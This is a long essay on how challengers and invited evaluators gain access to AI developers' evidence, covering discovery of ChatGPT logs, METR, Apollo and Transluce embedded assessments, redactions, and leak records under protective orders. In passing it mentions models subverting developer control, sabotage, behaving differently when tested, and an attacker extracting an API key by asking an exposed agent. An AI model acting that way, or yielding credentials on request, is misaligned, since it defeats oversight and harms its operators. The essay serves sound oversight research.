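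An expert looking for something a model rarely does has to ask it many questions, so a limit on queries also limits what she can find. OpenAI had some reason to want a limit, since an opponent who pays nothing has little reason to stop. But retail prices were a poor basis for the charge because they are set to earn money from customers, which is the complaint in the headline of Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024). It would be fairer to charge for the computing power the tests use. The dispute was still open in mid-November 2024, and it is unclear how it ended.

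A challenger's own tests can also become evidence. The Times's complaint included an exhibit showing ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles, and OpenAI accused the Times of manipulating the prompts to get that result. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit and to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable, because ten copied articles in ten attempts would show that ChatGPT copies far more readily than ten in ten thousand would. If the virologist tests a model before suing, she should keep a record of every attempt, including those that failed.

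### Have courts opened the weights?

None of the orders described here gave the plaintiffs' experts a model's weights or let them examine the weights in a secure room. It is unclear whether a court has allowed either in any other case.

The protective order in the authors' lawsuit does not mention a model's weights, and its definition of source code, like the Californian template's, leaves unclear whether they are covered. Even if they are, the rules for source code would be of little use. They let an expert print up to 50 consecutive pages, but nobody can learn much by reading weights on paper. An expert would need powerful hardware and permission to run and modify the model.

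Copyright plaintiffs can often manage without the model's weights. The training data shows what the company copied, and the answers show what the model reproduces. The virologist needs the weights more because she wants to know what someone could make the model do after removing its safeguards.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs because they might show the model reproducing their articles for users. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI objected that this affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. That October, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to keep the logs, with some exceptions (U.S. District Court for the Southern District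 of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025)).

The newspapers and OpenAI also had to agree on a sample of conversations. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it compresses old conversations and must unpack them before it can search their text. The newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The newspapers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's offer. They chose the conversations from a list of basic details such as dates, and OpenAI began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the text.

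In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample the newspapers would receive. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant conversations, which it proposed finding with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for strings of words that also appear in the newspapers' articles. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI suggested, the newspapers could study general patterns of use with classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type without anyone reading them.

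That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered the sample, so the judge there had not needed to weigh users' privacy. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google read the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

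OpenAI's best argument was that removing names does not make a conversation anonymous or harmless. The process left in medical details, financial information and confidential computer code. OpenAI cited a 2006 case in which AOL published search records from 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own employees' chat logs, which contained the same kind of private information.

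Wang nevertheless confirmed her order in December. She found that conversations without newspaper content were also relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defence relied partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. She thought users were protected well enough because the logs had been cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a protective order applied. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026). The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the callers because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI says it has complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

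I think the judges could have done more for users, for example by starting with the conversations that matched an article and releasing others in stages. Under OpenAI's proposal, however, matching strings of words would have found copied passages but could have missed close paraphrases, and the newspapers would have depended on automated labels for nearly everything else. NASA had a similar problem when it relied on Toyota's own figure for memory use.

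In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers access to another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs had only recently been discovered, and the two sides were to discuss safeguards for users at a confidential conference, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Logs from before the filter matter because they show what the model did without it. For the same reason, the virologist would want logs from before a developer added its biological-weapon filters.

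### What would carry over to a safety dispute

The newspapers got this evidence because it was relevant to a legal claim. Copyright law lets an author sue over copying, and a judge can then consider whether a dataset or log would help prove the copying. Nobody can sue just because a developer's safety report seems unconvincing. The public-health group would need a legal claim, for instance that the developer had misled customers or caused an injury, and the virologist would see only evidence relevant to that claim.

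But a developer's defence can widen access. OpenAI relied on how people generally use ChatGPT, which made ordinary conversations relevant. If a developer told a court that its users hardly ever seek help with weapons, the virologist's lawyers could likewise argue that a broad sample of logs is relevant.

She might need a different kind of sample. The newspapers estimated that 20 million conversations would include a few hundred relevant ones. If serious attempts to get help with a weapon happen once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about two. She would do better with the conversations the developer's filters flagged, plus a random sample to check what the filters missed. Removing users' identities could also hide that one person had spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking chats, unless the developer replaced each identity with a consistent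 code.

The security terms would need more work. The copyright orders mainly protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and they let lawyers and experts keep printouts in a locked area at their own offices. A judge might accept that for a list of training documents but not for a model's detailed answers about making a virus more dangerous.

A strong claim is of little use to a challenger who can't pay to pursue it. By July 2026, the Times had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, including in a separate case against the search company Perplexity, according to O'Brien and Noveck. The Times can hope to recover some of that in damages, but a charity that only wanted to correct a safety claim could not. The charity would also have to wait for access. The newspapers first asked for logs in May 2024, and Stein didn't uphold the order for the 20 million until January 2026. An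 AI developer can release several new models in 20 months, so the virologist might win access to a model that hardly anyone still uses.

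## What can outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

Some outsiders have gained access to AI companies much faster than the newspapers did, because the companies invited them. Since 2025 evaluators have read unpublished safety reports at Anthropic and questioned its researchers, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work on its premises. Invited reviewers have no right to this access. The developer decides what they see and usually keeps the right to remove material from the reports they publish.

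### From one document to a desk in the office

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It gave redacted and unredacted drafts to the non-profit evaluator METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. This helps people who can read only the public version, because an outsider has checked what was removed. But the check depended on Anthropic's good faith, and METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

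METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument and redactions, and concludes that the company mostly presented its evidence clearly.

Checking redactions does not help if a company leaves the evidence out of its report. In its February 2026 report on automated research (the use of AI to develop better AI), Anthropic relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but published only summaries of them. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redaction. METR had seen some of the underlying material through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

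METR also ran a pilot with four companies in February and March 2026. The companies could redact the results and could drop out without public notice. The option to leave quietly makes it easier to persuade a nervous developer to join, but readers cannot tell whether an absent company never took part or left when it saw what METR was finding.

Under its older terms with METR, Anthropic could block publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments without altering their conclusions. Still, reviewers who want to publish have a reason to avoid provoking a veto, so the power to veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it.

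Anthropic had changed its terms by the time that review appeared. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They get company hardware, desks and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish.

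Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is dangerous or commercially valuable, the same reasons it gives for its redactions. Evaluators would instead see the material, publish their conclusions and share evidence for them. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed account of such access is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a project that began before the October announcement. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could appear faster than outsiders can assess them.

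Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the project inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

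Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines results from many tests into a single score, and METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because rival companies tune their models more closely to the tests. From these numbers alone, a sceptic could reasonably argue that the speed-up was small.

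METR's judgement also rested on evidence that the sceptic cannot see. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

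Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

This reason is plausible, because a rival would want to know which research methods work and what is slowing Anthropic down. There is also a safety argument, since anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want to help every company speed up. But the reason applies to almost all the evidence that would help answer this question, and it also serves Anthropic's business. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have released some of that evidence in a coarser form, such as a range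 instead of an exact figure.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. An opposing expert who read the same material might have made a good case for 1.3, but nobody outside the two organisations is able to try.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

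Access to the private files did produce one finding that a critic could not have reached from public sources. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The private report also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

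METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could have pictured a speed-up of 1.3 and would not have guessed that the company considered more than 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

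Anthropic could have redacted the comparison between the two versions and let METR publish it. The comparison became public in November, about three months after the report it corrected.

A virologist who doubts a developer's claim about biological weapons could ask for the private version of the disputed paragraph before asking for model weights or millions of logs. This is a smaller request, and comparing the private version with the published one may show her where the company is less certain than it sounds in public.

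### OpenAI's four agreements

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that the company would match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part.

The evaluator Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. They can use selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

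METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gets six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff may read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

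The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in working out what happens inside a model. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which is deeper access than any of the copyright orders gave an opposing expert. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

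The programme disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say it falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

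The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | What the evaluator sees | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | One internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | METR reported that there were none |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 assessment | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
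| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information on request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, their reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information on request, and all results on internal-only models | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

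Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the last column "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal. It is better than cutting material from a report without disclosing the cuts. Readers can use it to judge how much to trust a conclusion, but not to test whether the conclusion is right.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Transluce will be able to study such a model and tell OpenAI what it finds, but it can publish results only about models already on sale.

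Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This resembles filing a secret expert report with a judge, except that the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but does not say whether Transluce could publish a disputed passage if the committee sided with OpenAI.

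Access terms can also delay publication. OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors in September, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix findings before publication. This is normal good practice for a security hole, but when the finding concerns a disputed safety claim, it gives the company a chance to change the system before anyone reads that the claim was wrong.

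### When a member of staff tells an evaluator something

An unusual rule in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a sensible case for attestation, because an employee may be mistaken or speak loosely, while an attested statement commits the company. Attestation doesn't guarantee accuracy, but if Toyota had been required to formally attest to the incorrect information it emailed to NASA, someone senior might have checked the facts before signing.

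The rule also gives OpenAI control over remarks that would embarrass it. At Anthropic, METR was able to report informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo would probably need the company's approval to publish a similar poll.

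By then, staff at OpenAI had another reason to be careful. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

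The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The published accounts do not include what anyone told METR, so an outsider cannot judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about which secrets its staff may share. But embedded evaluators rely heavily on employees to tell them where to look. Employees will say less if they think a conversation could get them fired, and the evaluator might never know what it missed. A written list of what staff may discuss, agreed with the evaluator beforehand, would protect the employees as well as the company.

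### How METR keeps a company's secrets

METR works with several competing developers, so each needs to trust that its secrets will not reach the others. In February 2026, METR described how it sorts information into six levels, from public material to projects that only a few of its staff may know about. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so nobody has to remember it.

When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even in private conversations where everyone knows which model it is, and they refer to the company as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers. They work on a separate, secret copy of METR's testing code.

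New employees get one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. The policy covers some less obvious leaks. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. Telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model can reveal, by elimination, which one it does have. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what an employee has learned at work. Staff record and review slips and near-misses.

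METR supports these habits with technical controls. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, METR restricts which programs can run on its computers, and software monitors for unusual access to data. METR has disclosed two security incidents but believes that neither exposed sensitive information (METR, 2026).

METR's controls are stricter in some ways than a court's protective order, which relies on experts to lock up their papers and obey the rules. But an expert who breaks a court order can go to jail, whereas METR imposes its controls on itself. METR also has an incentive to prevent leaks, since one could end its access to every developer at once.

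The policy also limits what METR's staff can do for a challenger. They must rely only on public information when they comment on AI developers, and should avoid sweeping judgements about a company outside official publications. A METR researcher who had seen non-public evidence against a developer's biology claim could not simply tell the virologist that it supported her challenge.

### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

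In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that private judgements of this kind are a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, but she wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

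She thinks readers have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let AI companies copy each other's safety methods, which competitors find socially and legally difficult to discuss in private. It would also bring in outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company staff from faster AI development. And it would let people judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

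She accepts that evaluators have limited time and must leave out some intellectual property. The Hugging Face report explained its methods without including its prompts or code, but she says a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, does not meet that standard. METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

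The argument for confidential access is that outsiders miss some risks without it. Apollo Research points out that evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and many risks depend as much on how a company supervises a model as on the model itself. Evaluators have to be inside the company to study these things, and few companies would let them in if evaluators could publish everything they saw.

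Cotra and Apollo mostly want the same investigations. They would disagree about whether to accept deep access on condition that the best evidence stays secret. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that accepting can be worthwhile, since without that work the public would have neither the 1.97 figure nor an outside estimate of the acceleration. The danger is that a company will use such access as a substitute for publication and point to its evaluators whenever someone asks for the data, as Anthropic comes close to doing in its explanation of its programme.

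Showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator who had no part in the first assessment could reduce the problem. If both reached similar conclusions, readers would have more reason to believe them. This would test the judgement that outside scientists currently have to take on trust, though it would not give them the evidence Cotra wants them to have. It would also take little extra work, because Anthropic has already gathered the material.

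Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about how companies train and supervise their models. It would apply poorly to detailed answers about making a virus, because the goal there is to keep others from copying the work.

### Can an invited evaluator stand in for an opponent?

METR has shown that an invited evaluator can be a tough critic. METR (2026) rejected the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report, objecting that the staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. An opposing expert would raise the same sort of objections. METR can also afford to lose a client, since it took no fee for the Anthropic assessment and its *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

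But Anthropic still controlled the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In a lawsuit, the expert's side could have asked a judge to order the company to continue. METR could only report this, and it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

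Outside evaluators may also be candidates for jobs at the companies they evaluate. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague who did not share it reviewed that person's work. Under the Northern District of California's template order, a specialist whom a party expects to hire as an employee cannot serve as an expert. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which suggests that OpenAI expects the same problem.

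The larger difference is that METR's job was to give its best estimate of the acceleration, so it would have been wrong for it to argue only for the most alarming reading. An opposing expert would have made the strongest case against Anthropic's figure, and the company's experts would have answered it. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here, such an argument can bring out an interpretation that a team seeking agreement would set aside.

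An invited evaluator also does not have to answer the challenger's question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which is close to what an opponent does, but the developer writes those claims. If the developer makes no claim about how much its model helps an untrained person make a virus, an evaluator who tests only those claims will not measure this. The public-health group could ask an embedded evaluator to investigate its questions, but either the evaluator or the company could decline.

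An evaluator's report could still help a challenger get access of her own. Edwin Lyman, the physicist who opposed the plutonium fuel at Catawba, had to argue that documents he had never read were indispensable. METR's table of redacted evidence shows what kinds of material exist and which conclusions depend on them. With a similar table for a developer's biology tests, the virologist could ask a tribunal for particular items and explain why she needed each one.

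## How often does shared secret material leak?

When the nuclear commissioners kept documents from Edwin Lyman, they argued that the risk of a breach grows with each person given access. The size of that increase is hard to estimate because US courts publish no regular count of broken protective orders, and the cases that reach the news are the dramatic ones. But one US trade agency has published summaries of its breaches since 1991.

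### Breaches at a trade agency

The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether unfairly priced or subsidised imports are hurting American producers, and whether imports infringe patents and similar rights. Companies on both sides give it secrets such as prices, customers' names and product designs. Their opponents' lawyers can read these under an administrative protective order, which is much like an attorneys'-eyes-only order except that the ITC issues it and punishes breaches.

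The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) sets out the terms of these orders. In disputes about import prices, many of the terms match the Californian template, including locked storage and a 60-day deadline for returning or destroying copies. Anyone who writes a document containing secrets must bracket them so they can be removed from the public version. Economists and other consultants can also get access, usually under a lawyer's supervision. In patent disputes, technical experts agree to the order themselves.

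The table compares the number of breach cases that the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) closed each fiscal year with the number of trade disputes it completed. The dispute counts come from the ITC's *Annual Performance Report, FY 2024*.

| Fiscal year | Breach cases | Disputes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 136 |
| 2021 | 1 | 131 |
| 2022 | 10 | 142 |
| 2023 | 9 | 124 |
| 2024 | 4 | 110 |
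| Total | 25 | 643 |

That is about 4 breach cases for every 100 disputes. The rate is rough because a breach case counts in the year it closes, which may be long after the dispute ended. One case can also cover several leaks. The count leaves out breaches that the agency's judges handled while a patent dispute was still before them. The ITC doesn't publish how many people it admits, so nobody can work out a rate per person.

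The yearly figures also vary too much to show a trend. International Trade Compliance Update's *US ITC issues summary of commission practice relating to administrative protective orders* (2018) covers nine breach investigations from 2016, while the U.S. International Trade Commission (2018) reported one from 2017.

### Mostly bad redaction

The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) found that the exposure was accidental in all 25 cases. Typically, a law firm filed the public version of a document and left a secret in it. The ITC's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2022) describes one such filing involving 18 lawyers at one firm. Each had a chance to spot the secret in a footnote, but none did until the day after the firm filed it. At another firm, a paralegal hid secrets by turning the text white, but anyone who received the file could recover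 them.

Experts made similar mistakes. One copied a sentence from a confidential ruling into six reports for a different court. His firm required him to check such passages against the public version, but he didn't. An economic consultant made a slide that revealed pricing data. It went to unauthorised people at two meetings, and then the consultant's firm put it on a large screen at a public hearing, where an ITC employee noticed it.

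The case closest to a deliberate breach is in the summary from the U.S. International Trade Commission (2023). Lawyers at one firm knowingly used a secret exhibit to prepare a filing in a related lawsuit before they had an agreement that allowed it. When the other side refused their request for permission, they told a junior colleague to remove the exhibit. He passed the instruction to the administrative staff and checked the new exhibit list, but nobody opened the exhibits themselves, and the firm filed the secret material publicly.

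A company's own lawyers can also miss its secrets. In another case from the same year, a firm sent its draft to the opposing lawyers and asked whether it contained any of their client's confidential information, and they approved it by mistake. The virologist's side could likewise ask the developer to check her report before anyone else reads it, but the developer might miss something.

The ITC can ban someone from practising before it for up to seven years or refer the case to prosecutors. In these 25 cases it sent only warning letters and private reprimands, and it normally keeps the recipients' names confidential. These penalties were lenient, but most of the people involved had made a first mistake and acted quickly to limit the damage. Heavy penalties for accidental leaks would also give people a reason not to report them.

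### The leaks nobody counts

Every count of leaks is too low because it includes only those that somebody noticed. In 13 of the 23 ITC cases from 2022 to 2024, someone outside the responsible firm noticed first, usually the opposing lawyers. In three more, the firm found out only because a client, another recipient or a litigant in an unrelated case had come across the material. In the last of these, 79 exhibits had been open to the public for about 15 months, and the firm spent more than 1,000 hours dealing with the leak.

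A year and a half after a dispute ended, another firm discovered that it had kept secret material it should have destroyed, and that one of its lawyers had used a secret document as a template in a different case. The firm reported this and said it had destroyed everything. About five years later, it found more of the same material in a misnamed folder.

If outsiders and firms together notice only half of all breaches, the true rate is about 8 per 100 disputes. Nobody knows what fraction they actually notice. It is probably highest for public filings, because opposing lawyers read them and can recognize their own client's secrets. A consultant who tells a client a rival's prices in conversation leaves no document, and people who leak on purpose try to hide it. The ITC's figures are therefore good evidence that careless redaction is common, but only weak evidence that deliberate leaks are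 rare.

### An expert and a lawyer who leaked on purpose

In the early 2000s, thousands of patients sued the drug company Eli Lilly, saying that its antipsychotic Zyprexa had caused weight gain and diabetes. David Egilman, a physician and an expert for the patients, could read Lilly's internal documents under a protective order. The order required him to tell Lilly if someone subpoenaed the documents in another case, and to give the company a reasonable chance to object.

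In December 2006, James Gottstein, a lawyer who campaigned against forced psychiatric treatment, subpoenaed Egilman in an unrelated case in Alaska. Egilman sent him the documents before Lilly had a proper chance to object. Gottstein passed copies to others, including the New York Times reporter Alex Berenson, and on December 17 the Times began publishing articles that accused Lilly of playing down the drug's risks.

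Judge Jack Weinstein found in February 2007 that the three men had conspired to get around his order. He told the recipients to return the documents, but copies were already on the internet. He declined to order websites to remove them because such an order was unlikely to work. Egilman later agreed to pay Lilly $100,000. In 2009 Lilly pleaded guilty to promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle criminal and civil claims.

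Egilman was a qualified expert with a legitimate reason to see the documents. He broke the protective order even though it bound him personally, and many people would say the public benefited. An expert who finds evidence of a serious danger has a strong motive to leak if the order forbids her to tell anyone who could act on it. An order could weaken that motive by letting her report the danger confidentially to a regulator. The Californian template does not allow such reports.

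*Dominion v. Byrne* is a less sympathetic example. The voting-machine company Dominion sued Patrick Byrne, the former chief executive of the retailer Overstock, for defamation over his claims that it had helped rig the 2020 US presidential election. Byrne's lawyer, Stefanie Lambert, agreed in writing to obey the protective order and received Dominion's internal documents. In March 2024 it emerged that she had given some of them to Dar Leaf, a Michigan sheriff who was pursuing claims of election fraud, and an account in his name posted many of them on X. Dominion told the court that its staff had received new threats as a result.

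Lambert admitted passing on the documents but said they were evidence of crimes that she was entitled to report to law enforcement. Magistrate Judge Moxila Upadhyaya rejected this defence and removed her from the case in August 2024. An order that allowed confidential reports to regulators would have to name those regulators, because otherwise someone could make the material public through any sympathetic official.

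Neither leaker worked for a competitor, so the usual checks on an expert's past employers and clients would have missed both, though Lambert was already facing criminal charges in Michigan over access to voting machines, which was a clear warning. Courts could also consider people's opinions, but most opposing experts believe the other side is wrong, and excluding everyone with strong views would leave challengers with few people to hire.

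### Apple's licence terms

The best-known accident happened in a patent case between Apple and Samsung, in the same court that publishes the Californian template. Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had received the terms on which Apple licensed patents from Nokia and other companies, and an expert for Samsung used them in a draft report on damages. In March 2012 the firm prepared a redacted copy for Samsung but left some of the terms in, then put it on a file-sharing site that Samsung's staff could use. The terms, or directions for finding them, then reached more than fifty Samsung employees, including executives who negotiated licences.

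Apple learned of the leak because of a June 2013 meeting at which Nokia and Samsung were negotiating a licence. A Nokia executive said under oath that a Samsung executive had told him there that he knew the terms of Nokia's deal with Apple. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered an investigation that October. In January 2014 he found that Quinn Emanuel had failed to protect the information and ordered it to pay the roughly $2 million in costs that the leak had caused Apple and Nokia. He did not find enough evidence that anyone had deliberately leaked or misused the terms.

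The report had been circulating for more than a year by then. If nobody at Samsung had mentioned the terms to Nokia, the leak might never have appeared in any record. The $2 million covered only legal costs, not whatever bargaining advantage Nokia had lost, which would have been very hard to price.

### Two attacks on METR

Outsiders who wanted METR's access to AI models caused its two incidents, and METR (2026) believes neither exposed sensitive information. Nobody at METR leaked anything on purpose or redacted a report badly.

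In March 2026 a METR researcher who had no access to companies' secrets was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault in its software, which an AI model had largely written, silently turned the login off. An attacker found the site, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and got the key to METR's access to a developer's public models by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in computing credits.

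METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests. The developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending limit on the key. The key did not give access to any unreleased models. If the researcher had been working on one, the same mistake could have been much worse.

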